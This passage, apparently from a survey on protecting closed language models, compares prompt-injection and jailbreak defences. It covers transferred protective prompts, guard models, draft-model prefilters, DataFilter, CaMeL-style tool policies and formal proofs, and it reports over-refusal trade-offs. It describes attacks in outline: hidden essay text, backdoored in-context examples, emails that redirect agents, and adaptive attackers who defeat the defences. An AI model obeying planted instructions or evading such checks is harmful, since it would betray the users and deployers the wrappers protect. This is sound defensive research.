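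Liu and colleagues tuned an instruction that asks a model to detect prompt injections. The setting was a university course where a language model graded essays and some students hid text in theirs to raise their marks. They tuned the wording on GPT-4.1-mini and gave it unchanged to three other models. They also repeated the full tuning process, for four rounds, directly on some of those models. The table shows the share of 143 manipulated essays that each model caught.

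| | Starting wording | Wording tuned on GPT-4.1-mini | Wording tuned on this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8% | 84% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 98% | not run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4% | 39% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1% | 15% | 34% |

Liu and colleagues note that the stronger models did well with instructions tuned on another model, while the weaker ones did badly. Strength clearly matters, since Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 62% of the essays before any tuning and GPT-4.1-nano did poorly even with instructions tuned on it. But weakness can't explain Flash-Lite's poor result, because it caught 89% of the essays once the instructions were tuned on it.

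The borrowed wording seems to have failed on Flash-Lite because it set a much stricter standard of proof there than on GPT-4.1-mini. Flash-Lite flagged none of 100 honest essays with the borrowed wording and 19 with its own, while the false-alarm rate on GPT-4.1-mini was 11%. The opposite can also happen, where a revision that looks harmless on the surrogate causes so many false alarms on the target that the wrapper becomes unusable. As the wording evolved, false alarms on GPT-4.1-mini stayed between 9% and 12% from the first round on, but on the full-size Flash model (labelled 2.0 in this table and 2.5 in the detection results) they swung between 8% and 49%.

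Other evidence counts against strength as a general explanation. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against AI agents, found no consistent link between a model's size and its robustness. The trade-off between security and usefulness from adding a protective prompt also depended on the model.

### One instruction, seven models

The low undefended rates in the 2024 tables were a weakness. *SafeRedirect* (Pan, Wu and Yao, 2026) started from much higher rates. It studied a failure in which a model produces harmful text because a professional task cannot be completed without it. Across seven models, the average unsafe rate was 71.2% with no defense, and a generic instruction to check requests for harm lowered it only to 55.0%.

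Their own instruction describes the situation in detail, allows the model to let the task fail, prescribes a one-word refusal, and forbids filling in the missing content. It lowered the average unsafe rate to 8.0%, but results varied widely between models, with 0% on GPT-5.2, 4.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 17.0% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 26.7% on MiniMax M2.7. The rates without a defense do not predict this order, since Claude started at 82.7% and Gemini at 65.0%.

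Even on one model, the instruction's effect varied by task. Gemini's undefended rates on the three tasks were almost equal, but the instruction lowered them from 63% to 17% on the first, from 64% to 1% on the second and from 68% to 33% on the third. A deployer who had tested only the second task would have concluded that the instruction works almost perfectly on Gemini.

Pan and colleagues then changed one part of the instruction at a time on three of the models. The table gives the average unsafe rates.

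| | Grok 4.1 Fast | Kimi K2.5 | MiniMax M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 4.0% | 3.0% | 26.7% |
| Without permission to fail | 49.3% | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| Without the one-word refusal | 81.7% | 2.7% | 40.3% |
| Without the ban on filling in content | 3.0% | 23.3% | 50.3% |
| With a vaguer description of the situation | 90.3% | 15.3% | 50.0% |

Tuning an instruction on one model can make it fail on another. A search run only on Kimi could drop the one-word refusal, because removing it makes no difference there. If a deployer then used the shortened instruction on Grok, the unsafe rate would be about 82%, compared with 4% for the full text. Permission to fail and the detailed description helped on all three models, so a longer text with some redundant parts may be safer than the shortest one that works on the surrogate.

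These rates include only answers that received the top score on a five-point scale of harm, so less harmful answers counted as safe. None of the paper's four research questions concerns harmless requests. That matters because some firms legitimately need content that the instruction forbids, for example to test a filter for abusive messages.

### Moving examples between models

A deployer can also protect a model by adding examples to its prompt. Models often learn a task from a few worked examples there. If the pharmacy takes these from a shared template, an attacker may have planted some that produce a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain phrase appears. In *ICLShield*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) defend against this by adding clean examples. They pick half for their similarity to the suspect prompt and half for the model's high confidence in the right answer. They could not get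 the numbers needed for either choice from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so they used open models to select the examples.

When the task was to sort news articles by topic, the attack success rate fell from 11.8% to 2.3% on GPT-4o and from 5.6% to 0.3% on GPT-3.5. When the task was to classify sentences as positive or negative, the rate fell from about 7% to just under 4% on both models. The same attack had succeeded more than 90% of the time on several open models, so it was already failing far more often on the closed models, even without the protective instructions.

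It is also unclear whether choosing the clean examples on an open model helped protect the closed models. In a test on a small open model, clean examples picked at random also gave some protection. Ren and colleagues report no such comparison for the closed models, so their result shows only that extra clean examples helped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

### Does readable wording carry over better?

Plain language plausibly transfers between models better than strings of symbols, since every model has learned what "refuse" means. The best evidence for this comes from attacks. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), readable jailbreaks found on Vicuna transferred to other models better than optimised strings did, except on GPT-3.5. The suggested reason is that models trained on similar data share weaknesses in how they handle meaning.

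The evidence from protective instructions is mixed. The plain-English instructions from AEGIS failed on GPT-4.1-nano, while the unreadable prefix tuned on Vicuna worked on GPT-4. Mo and colleagues suspect that being unreadable helped their prefix resist attacks written in other languages or encodings. The success rate of one such attack on GPT-3.5 fell from 32% to 2% with the prefix and to 13% with the hand-written reminder.

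Readable wording may also work for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Xiong and colleagues searched only among fluent sentences, by swapping synonyms, recombining sentences and having GPT-4 rewrite them. The best sentence they found for Llama 2 was "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question." It cut the average attack success rate from 51.5% to 3.8%, though it doesn't mention harm. The best one for Mistral 7B was an instruction to begin with "I'm sorry" if the query concerns "defective components", which cut the rate from 98.5% to 2.0%. Nobody could have predicted from the meaning of these sentences which model each would protect.

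Xiong and colleagues ran a separate search on each model, with opposite settings. The search on Llama 2 gave helpfulness ten times as much weight as refusal, and the search on Mistral did the reverse. Their evidence that the method generalizes therefore supports repeating the search on each model, not reusing one model's instruction on another. None of these papers tested readability directly by tuning one readable and one unreadable instruction on the same surrogate and trying both on the same closed model.

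### Choosing which model to tune on

AEGIS found that wording tuned on GPT-4.1-mini did worst on GPT-4.1-nano, also from OpenAI, and best on a Google model. A deployer who has to borrow wording therefore has some reason to doubt that wording tuned on a model from the same provider will work better.

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tested this on a much larger scale. Their protective text was a single example of an attack followed by a refusal. For each of 23 models they picked the best of 220 such examples, and then tried the winners on 51 other models. They also measured how differently any two models behave, using only their answers:

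*D* = √[ (1/*m*) × the sum over *m* prompts of ‖*u* − *v*‖² ],

where *u* and *v* are the two models' average answers to a prompt, which a separate program has turned into lists of numbers. *D* is small when two models give similar answers to the same prompts.

Protection weakened steadily as *D* grew. Choosing a model from the same provider was no better than choosing one at random. An example tuned on a random other model did no better than an example picked without tuning when Helm and colleagues counted successful attacks by looking for refusal phrases, but it had a modest advantage when a language model judged the answers.

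Instructions borrowed from the most similar model worked better than those from a model by the same provider, but the size of the gain depends on how attack success is measured. By the phrase count, attack success fell by 32.7 points with the most similar model and 28.6 with the same-provider model. By the language-model judge, it fell by 22.1 and 21.2 points. A deployer can calculate *D* through an API, so this is an easy way to choose a surrogate, though the benefit may be only about one point.

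The examples also made models refuse more harmless requests. Among the models used for tuning, the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 73% to 41%. On attacks held back from the tuning, Helm and colleagues found that harmful answers fell by about as much as answers to harmless prompts, so the examples were mostly making the models refuse more of everything.

### What success on one model is worth

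A protective instruction that works well on one model is worth trying on another, but the first result does not show how well it will work there. In AEGIS, the same text caught between 15% and 98% of injections depending on the model, and knowing the provider did not help predict the rate. An instruction can also do better on the target model than on the one it was tuned on, so a poor first result does not rule it out.

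Testing the target model directly with 300 attack prompts costs about $8 at the prices used earlier for GPT-6.1 Sol. If none of them succeeds, the true success rate for attacks of that kind is below 1% with 95% confidence. The deployer can first use a surrogate model to narrow hundreds of candidate wordings down to a few. The deployer also needs a set of harmless requests from its own customers, because wording can change the false alarm rate as much as the detection rate.

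Even a test result from the model in use covers only the attacks tested. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker adapted over hundreds of rounds, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that protective wording cut GPT-4.1-mini's failure rate from 100% to 1%, but that an attacker got past the model's strongest single instruction every time within 50 queries.

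In later measurements in the same paper, GPT-4.1-mini had an undefended failure rate of 0%, and the cause is unknown. A deployer who tested an instruction in that period would have seen a perfect score even if the instruction had no effect. Deployers therefore have to measure the failure rate with and without the instruction on the same model, with the same prompts, on the same day.

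## Filtering prompts and answers, and choosing among answers

A protective instruction helps only if the closed model follows it, but a filter sits outside the model and can stop a request or an answer whatever the model does. The usual filter is a guard model, which the pharmacy can place before or after the closed model. A guard placed before it receives only the customer's message *x* and returns a verdict *g*(*x*), safe or unsafe. A guard placed after it receives both the message and the answer *y*, and returns *g*(*x*, *y*). Some guards, such as Meta's Llama Guard, can do both.

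A guard can often judge an ambiguous prompt by reading the model's answer. "How much of this is too much?" could come from a careful parent or from someone planning an overdose, but the answer shows what either of them would receive. Jailbreaks exploit the same ambiguity. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, found that Llama Guard 2 caught only 71.6% of one family of jailbreaks when it was given only the prompts. Checking answers is more expensive and slower, though, because the pharmacy pays for answers it may throw away and the customer waits while the guard reads them.

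### Does it matter which model wrote the answer?

A guard's output depends only on the text it checks, so this wrapper seems to avoid the problem of transfer. The pharmacy could test a guard on its own machines, use it with any closed model, and keep using it when the provider changes that model.

The evidence on answers contradicts this. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested guards on several models' answers to jailbreaks. The guards' accuracy and the reliability of their confidence both varied considerably depending on which model had written the answers. The paper attributes this to the guards' training data. WildGuard, which was trained on a wider mix of answers, held up better than Llama Guard, which was trained on answers from Meta's own models.

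*ExpGuard* (2026) found a similar effect by training two versions of the same guard, the second on answers from a stronger model. The second version did better on specialised questions and worse on general benchmarks. The paper's explanation is that older or smaller models wrote the answers in many of those benchmarks. If so, a guard can score well on answers quite unlike those a current closed model writes.

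Many assistants look up documents before they reply, as the pharmacy's might fetch a leaflet. These documents can change a guard's verdict even when they are harmless. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested five guards on 6,795 harmful requests and on eight open models' answers to them, with and without five harmless Wikipedia passages. The passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on requests and 8.4% of those on answers. Of the changed verdicts on requests, 72% had been right without the passages. Even one passage changed many verdicts, and adding more had little further effect.

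Of the five guards, the open model GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable on requests but the least stable on answers, so a deployer has to test a guard on the type of text it will check. The pharmacy could avoid the effect by hiding the leaflet from the guard, but then the guard couldn't compare the answer with it.

A guard therefore has to work on the texts that the pharmacy handles, which may differ in wording, subject, format or author from those its developers trained and tested it on.

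### Prompts the guard has not met

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones, most of which presented a harmful request as ordinary professional business. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new ones was 33.8%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

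The two sets also differ in their mix of harmful and harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, so a guard that rarely flags anything still classifies many of the public prompts correctly, whereas 135 of the 145 new prompts are harmful. Young's totals allow a rough estimate of the share of harmful prompts each guard caught. The ranges below allow for the ten harmless new prompts, whose results the paper does not list separately.

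| | Correct, public | Correct, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The three guards with the best public scores missed far more of the new attacks. LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy without getting noticeably worse at catching harmful prompts, because it was already missing nearly four in five. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, and Young recommends it where new attacks are likely. But it let through only 66% of harmless prompts, a rate few businesses could accept.

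Qwen3Guard's developers may have trained it on some of the public prompts, but Young notes that the results cannot prove this. Some of the labels are also debatable. One of the paper's examples of a disguised attack is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up access), which any IT department might ask.

Guards also flag harmless prompts by mistake. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a test on harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injections. Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite raised more false alarms as the number of these words increased, while the paper's own guard raised none. A guard that raises such false alarms and also misses attacks that lack these words is probably relying heavily on vocabulary.

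Two of the ten guards Young tested sometimes answered the prompt instead of judging it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6% of its outputs, and some of these contained content it should have blocked. A wrapper should therefore accept only a recognised verdict from its guard and treat any other output as "unsafe".

### New subjects and new formats

A deployer can train a guard further on its own labelled examples, without access to the closed model. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. They built GuardZoo by relabelling 32,460 samples from nine earlier datasets under 15 kinds of harm. Three models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, first labelled each sample. If all three agreed on whether it was harmful and in what way, the label stood. Human annotators decided the other 12,327 samples (38%).

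Before training on GuardZoo, the guards correctly classified 45% to 77% of its samples as harmful or harmless. Training raised this to between 87% and 89%, but the improvement did not carry over to new sources. Mo and colleagues kept two of the nine datasets out of training. The retrained Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 score of 37 on those two, compared with 91 on the sources it was trained on. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a guard catches most harmful items and most of the items it flags are harmful. The published figures imply that the guard missed more than 60% of the harmful samples in the two held-out datasets.

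The extra training may even have made the guard worse. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) ran a much smaller Qwen3Guard, without GuardZoo training, on the original versions of the same two datasets, and it scored 75 and 79. The new labels could account for some of the difference. Mo and colleagues also split the work among five specialist guards, with a router choosing which to run. This made the system better at naming the kind of harm, but it only matched a retrained Llama Guard 3 at telling harmful from harmless in the two held-out datasets, with an F1 of 66.

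More training data can also change the balance between the two kinds of error. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) found that as training data increased, its guard became more accurate on harmful inputs but gradually less accurate on harmless ones.

A change of format can hurt a filter's performance more than a change of subject. When an assistant places orders, the evidence of harm may be in a log of tool calls, such as an order the customer never requested. On ATBench, a benchmark of such logs, Pham and colleagues measured F1 scores of 7 out of 100 for Llama Guard 3 and 10 for the smallest Qwen3Guard.

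UniGuard is a version of the small Qwen3Guard trained to judge the same safety case consistently across formats. For the training data, a model rewrote 1,000 cases so that each could appear as a prompt, an answer, a conversation, a log of one agent's actions or a log of several agents' actions. The guard was trained to represent all versions of a case alike and give them the same verdict. It was also penalised for being more confident about one version than its results on the others justified. UniGuard gained an average of 45.12 F1 points over the original Qwen3Guard on three benchmarks. It scored 66 on ATBench, and 65 and 75 on two benchmarks in which the guard has to apply a written policy. On ordinary prompts and answers it lost about a third of a point.

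Pham and colleagues call these formats "unseen", but the training cases included agents' logs. ATBench was new in its layout and log length, and they do not claim robustness to new tools or new kinds of harm. UniGuard also makes many errors. It scored 65 on the policy benchmark, while GPT-5.2, acting as a guard, scored 82.

UniGuard's more realistic confidence may help the pharmacy more than its higher F1. The original guard's confidence differed from its accuracy by 40 to 49 points on average, and UniGuard's by 6 to 10. With a cut-off on confidence, UniGuard could decide 73–78% of cases by itself and pass the rest to a pharmacist. Without the penalty for overconfidence, the same guard could decide only 34–42%. The paper has no such figures for GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 because their APIs returned no log-probabilities.

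### Letting small models answer first

Cai and colleagues try to give the guard an answer to read before the pharmacy has paid for one. Their wrapper works in three steps:

1. A very small open model, with 125 or 135 million parameters, writes 20 draft answers to the customer's message.
2. Llama Guard 2 judges each draft together with the message. A refusal by the small model also counts as a sign of harm.
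3. If more than 15% of the drafts look unsafe, which means at least four of the 20, the wrapper refuses. Otherwise it sends the message to the main model.

The drafts can be poor, because the customer never sees them and only how often they are unsafe matters. In tests, ordinary prompts almost never produced an unsafe draft, while jailbreaks written for large models often produced at least a few. If the drafts were independent, a jailbreak that made 30% of them unsafe would reach the threshold of four unsafe drafts 89% of the time, compared with 13% for a jailbreak that made 10% unsafe.

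The better of the two draft models reduced missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with the same guard reading prompts alone. Results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32.9 points. Missed attacks fell by 57% for machine-generated strings but by only 7.74% for a family of jailbreaks that read like ordinary language. The average reduction was 17.4% compared with a guard that read the main model's actual answer, with a standard deviation of 44.7 points, so drafts sometimes did worse than the real answer.

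The draft model is a surrogate, so the transfer problem applies here too. The wrapper catches an attack only if the attack also affects the small model. If the small model isn't capable enough to follow a jailbreak, all its drafts may be harmless. All three target models were open (Llama 3 70B, Qwen 1.5 72B and Phi-3 medium), so the reduction on a closed model is unknown. Cai and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to fool the draft model and the main model at once, because the two models split text into tokens differently. That argument is weaker for attacks written in ordinary sentences, where the drafts helped least.

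The wrapper's speed advantage would also shrink with commercial APIs, which are usually much faster than the setup tested. The wrapper caught attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while waiting for the full answer took up to 334 seconds with a 72-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card.

Harmless prompts passed 98% of the time, the same as with the guard alone, but those prompts came from tests of general writing, reasoning and knowledge. A model this small could easily give a dangerous answer to an innocent question about doses, and the pharmacy would turn the customer away because of a mistake the closed model would not have made.

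### Correcting an answer or picking a safer one

A wrapper can also correct an answer. Aligner, a method from 2024, trains a small model to read a question and another model's answer, then write a corrected version. The small model needs only the text of the question and answer, so a deployer can use it on a closed model's answers. But the customer then reads the small model's version, and the small model may know less about medicines than the model it corrects.

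Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Safety Game*, leave the answers as they are and choose among several. Their paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The wrapper collects a handful of candidate answers, adds a stock refusal as a fallback, and scores each one for helpfulness and risk. Let *M* be how much more helpful an answer is than the fallback, and Δ how much riskier. The wrapper gives each answer a probability π, and chooses these probabilities to

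maximise the sum of π*M*, subject to the sum of πΔ ≤ *T*.

*T* is the extra risk the deployer will accept, and the probabilities add up to 1. This is a linear program, which standard software solves almost instantly at this size. The wrapper then draws one answer at random according to the probabilities.

Suppose a customer asks about a cold remedy and her blood-pressure tablets, the pharmacy sets *T* at 3, and the scores are as follows.

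| Answer | Extra helpfulness *M* | Extra risk Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, with products and doses | 8 | 6 |
| General, with the ingredient to avoid | 5 | 2 |
| Fallback: "Please ask a pharmacist" | 0 | 0 |

A simple filter would drop the detailed answer because its risk exceeds the limit and return the general one, for a helpfulness of 5. The linear program instead assigns the detailed answer probability *p* and the general one probability 1 − *p*. The average risk is 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which reaches the limit of 3 at *p* = 0.25. The average helpfulness is then 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 5 = 5.75.

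The limit holds only on average. One customer in four gets an answer with twice the permitted risk, which a pharmacy would find hard to defend. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh suggest that deployers who need repeatable behaviour could always return the most probable answer, which in this example is the general one. But if *T* were 4.5, the detailed answer would have a probability of 0.625, and every customer would get that answer, with its risk of 6.

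The wrapper can only choose well if its risk scores are accurate. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh prove that if no risk score is wrong by more than ε, using the stricter limit *T* − 2ε keeps the true average risk within *T*. The factor of two is needed because Δ compares two scores, and both can be wrong. With ε = 0.5, the limit in the example falls to 2, and the wrapper always gives the general answer. With ε = 1.5, the limit falls to 0, and only the fallback remains. A deployer has no obvious way to find ε for a real scorer, especially when a customer is trying to fool the scorer.

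In most of the experiments, the model being wrapped scored its own answers. The wrapper prompted it to judge whether each answer was helpful and whether it was harmful, and took the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the scores. The strongest closed models no longer return log-probabilities, so the pharmacy would have to get its risk scores from a guard model, and those scores would be subject to all of the guard model's weaknesses.

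Averaging scores on a logarithmic scale can also understate the chance of harm. An even mix of an answer with a 50% chance of harm and one with a 0.05% chance has an average chance of about 25%, but averaging the logarithms gives 1.6%. A deployer who wants to limit the chance of harm should use plain probabilities in the program.

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh compared their method with six other ways of choosing an answer, using five open models and four benchmarks. It did best, or tied for best, in 14 of the 20 combinations. It failed badly with the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, which was poor at scoring its own answers. On a benchmark of unsafe instructions, the method picked an answer that carried out the instruction 41.5% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the best alternative. Using a stronger outside scorer to rate the answers fixed the problem.

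Using the same risk scores from Llama Guard 3, the linear program chose a safe answer for 419 of 440 unsafe instructions, while the best of the simple filters tested did so for 338. This benchmark counts only refusals as safe, so a wrapper that refused everything would have scored 440. In a separate test on harmless prompts, the linear program refused no more often than the alternatives.

Generating the candidates costs more than choosing among them. Five answers cost about five times as much as one, before any scoring.

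### Removing planted instructions

Guards and answer-pickers pass or reject a whole text, which is clumsy when a web page contains ten useful paragraphs and one planted instruction. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that deletes the instruction and passes on the rest.

The filter is a version of Llama 3.1 8B. Wang and colleagues took about 19,000 harmless examples, each with a user's request and some text to work on. They inserted an instruction from another example into the text and trained the filter to return the text without it. Early versions sometimes generated new text after a deletion, so the researchers also included texts that break off abruptly to teach the filter to stop where its input stops.

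The filter also receives the user's request, because an instruction in a text may be what the user wants. Someone who asks for a summary of an email about the week's tasks needs the tasks left in. An earlier version that did not receive the request stopped every attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools, but did so by deleting every sentence that looked like an instruction.

The table shows results on AgentDojo with the closed model GPT-4o. Attack success is the highest success rate among four kinds of attack, and useful work is the share of tasks completed without an attack.

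| Defence | Attack success | Useful work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 81.4% |
| PromptGuard, a detector | 35.7% | 71.1% |
| DataSentinel, a detector | 36.7% | 36.6% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 21.8% | 82.5% |
| PromptArmor, in which GPT-4.1 finds the text to delete | 2.5% | 72.2% |
| DataFilter | 1.2% | 79.4% |

DataSentinel reduced the agent's useful work by more than half and stopped few of the strongest attacks. DataFilter reduced useful work by 2 points and added less than $0.0005 and 0.6 seconds per task.

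DataFilter's results also come closest to supporting the claim that a filter doesn't depend on the model behind it. On SEP, a benchmark of simpler tasks, six kinds of attack succeeded between 5% and 36% of the time on GPT-4o and between 69% and 95% on the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. With the filter, the ranges fell to 1–3% on GPT-4o and 2–5% on Llama.

The filter gives little protection against an attacker who knows about it and uses an automated search to find prompts that get past it. This search succeeded 83% of the time on AgentDojo, compared with 100% with no defence and 93% against PromptArmor. Prompts that people wrote to fool the filter succeeded no more than 1% of the time. Wang and colleagues call full knowledge of the defence unrealistic, but they have published the filter, so an attacker can practise on an exact copy.

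AgentDojo counts finished tasks, so it may miss a subtler problem with filtering. A medicine leaflet can contain a legitimate instruction, such as "Stop taking these tablets and call a doctor if you get a rash." If a filter deletes that instruction, the assistant can still write a fluent summary that omits the warning.

In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that can detect such losses. They inserted a question into each text so that obeying it, treating it as part of the text and ignoring it would each produce a different output. Suppose the task is to list the universities in a document, and the inserted question asks which state Stanford is in. The model answers "California" if it obeys the question, adds Stanford to its list if it treats the question as text, and leaves Stanford out if it ignores the question. *Security* is the share of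 cases in which the model doesn't obey the inserted question, and *fidelity* is the share in which the model doesn't ignore that question.

None of the 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting scored high on both security and fidelity. Llama 3.3 70B without a defence had the highest fidelity, 96.5%, but its security was 47.8%. The SecAlign defence raised its security to 99.3% but lowered its fidelity to 71.0%. For every 100 texts with an insertion, SecAlign prevented about 51 hijacks and lost about 25 more passages, so it is worth using unless a lost passage does more than twice as much harm as a hijack, as it might for a pharmacy that summarises safety warnings.

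The four defences in this study change the model itself, so the pharmacy could not add them to a closed model. The study did not test an outside filter, but closed models already ignore some text without any added defence. Claude Opus 4.6 ignored the inserted text in about 32% of cases, and any loss from a filter would add to that.

### Tuning the settings automatically

A deployer with several filters and protective instructions has to decide which to switch on and how strict to make them. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) used Optuna, a standard program for tuning settings, to make these choices for the open model Mistral 7B. Four optional instructions and three filter modes gave 48 possible combinations. Optuna tried 24 of them on 30 prompts each, and the best five were then tested on the full 150 prompts. This takes 1,470 requests,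 compared with 7,200 to test every combination in full, and it found settings about as good.

The pharmacy could run such a search directly on a closed model. At GPT-6.1 Sol's prices, 1,470 requests would cost about $38.

The experiment shows how easily such a search can optimise the wrong measure. The same classifier worked as both filter and judge, so the measured success rate of jailbreaks may make the filter look weaker than it was. That rate fell from 98% without any control to about 90% in most of the filtered configurations. In one mode, the filter replaced every answer that scored 0.5 or more for harm with a stock refusal. If the judge used the same cut-off, only those refusals could still count as harmful, probably because the classifier scores the prompt and answer together and the prompt is an obvious jailbreak. The 90% may therefore consist largely of blocked attacks, and Optuna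 was trying to minimise that number.

The modes' names are also misleading, because the "mild" filter blocked more answers than the "strict" one. The mild filter blocked answers scoring 0.5 or higher, while the strict filter blocked only those scoring 0.8 or higher.

The samples were also small. With ten prompts of each type, one prompt changes a rate by 10 points, and even with 50, the margin of error around a rate of 48% is about 14 points. Finally, the search never measured helpfulness. On harmless prompts, it counted only how often the classifier labeled the final answer harmful, so a wrapper that refused every request could have scored very well.

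## Limiting what the model is able to do

A filter can only stop an attack it recognises. When a model works through tools, the pharmacy can stop some attacks without recognising them, because its own software carries out each tool call, such as sending an email, moving money or running code. The pharmacy can write rules that apply to the call regardless of why the model made it.

For repeat orders, the pharmacy's ordering software might accept only medicines on the logged-in customer's prescription and deliver only to the address on file. A jailbreak may get the model to request something else, but the order still fails because the check is ordinary code that doesn't use the conversation as input. The check also doesn't depend on results from a surrogate model carrying over to the real one. If the provider replaces the model, the new one may request forbidden orders more or less often, but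 it still can't place them. This works only for tools that the pharmacy runs itself.

### Rules that code can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules such a check can enforce. The check must decide whether to allow each action before it happens, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. It must also allow any sequence of actions that obeys the rule. Ray proves that a check can meet both requirements only for rules that an agent breaks at a definite moment, and only if the check can keep the records it needs to detect that moment.

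A daily spending cap is such a rule. The check keeps a running total for each recipient and allows a transfer only if

spent today + new amount ≤ cap.

A check that caps spending at $200 blocks a $60 transfer if $150 has already been spent, whatever the model has read. A check can also enforce a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access. But no such check can enforce the rule "a confirmation must eventually follow every payment". The confirmation could always still come, so there is never a point at which the check should intervene, and it can't reverse a payment it has already allowed.

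Code can only partly enforce other rules. For "never email personal data to anyone off the approved list", the software can check whether the recipient is on the list. But deciding whether the message contains personal data requires judgment, usually by another model, which makes mistakes like any guard model.

### Keeping the plan apart from the data

Rules this simple don't suit an office assistant that handles many kinds of requests. A tool call that sends a file to an outside address can look the same whether the user requested it or an attacker planted the instruction. To tell the two cases apart, the software has to track where the address came from.

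CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps track of this. It develops a proposal that the programmer Simon Willison made in 2023, to have one model plan and another read untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years in which he had seen very little progress. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe it, the design works as follows:

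1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes the whole task as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It sees no emails, web pages or other untrusted text.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the results in variables that the planning model never reads.
3. When a step involves reading untrusted text, such as finding an address in an email, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
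4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose a pharmacist types, "Send the stock report to the address in Maria's latest email." An attacker posing as Maria has sent an email telling the assistant to forward the report to an address the attacker controls. The plan has four steps.

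| Step | Result | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Find Maria's latest email | The attacker's email | Untrusted |
| Ask the quarantined model for the address | The attacker's address | Untrusted, because it came from the email |
| Fetch the stock report | The report | Trusted |
| Send the report to the address | Refused | |

The pharmacy's policy allows a file to go only to an address that the user typed or that is in the company address book. This address came from an email, so the interpreter blocks the call, even though the email fooled the quarantined model. If the email had also contained a request for customer records, that request would have had no effect, because the plan contains no step that fetches them.

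The policy would also block the call if the email really were from Maria. The pharmacist could then type the address herself, or ask the assistant to look Maria up in the address book.

### What one can prove without knowing the model

CaMeL's designers argued that its structure makes it secure, but left a formal proof to later work. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of what a simpler rule achieves. Under this rule, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the software withdraws every tool that a planted instruction could use and does not restore those tools during that session.

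The theorem compares the agent with an imaginary twin that runs the same plan under the same rule, but whose model never obeys planted instructions. The agent is secure if an attacker can learn from it only what they could have learned from the twin. Suppose a user lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. A planted instruction to send the calendar reveals only what an ordinary meeting request would. But if the instruction gets the assistant to add a password-reset code, the agent is not secure, because the twin would never have sent the code.

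With the tools withdrawn, the agent and its twin look the same from outside. The software blocks every call that a planted instruction causes, the attacker sees no trace of the blocked calls, and the twin also takes every other step the agent takes. The proof does not depend on which texts the model obeys, so it also covers untested models.

The theorem also assumes that each planted instruction causes only one tool call, and that secret data and earlier refusals do not affect when the model obeys. The attacker is assumed to read the messages that reach them but learn nothing from when those messages arrive. Most importantly, the theorem assumes that the agent follows a plan made before it read anything untrusted. In the ordinary tool loop, the model picks each call after seeing the previous result, so there is no such plan and the theorem does not apply. Withdrawing the tools would still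 block those calls.

Dongol also worked through 25 small agents, many of them with weaker rules, and several failed in ways a deployer could easily overlook:

- Withdrawing the sending tool after the email has arrived is too late, because the model can obey the email in between.
- If a user approves "one email", a planted instruction can use up the approval and send something else. Approving the exact message and recipient prevents this.
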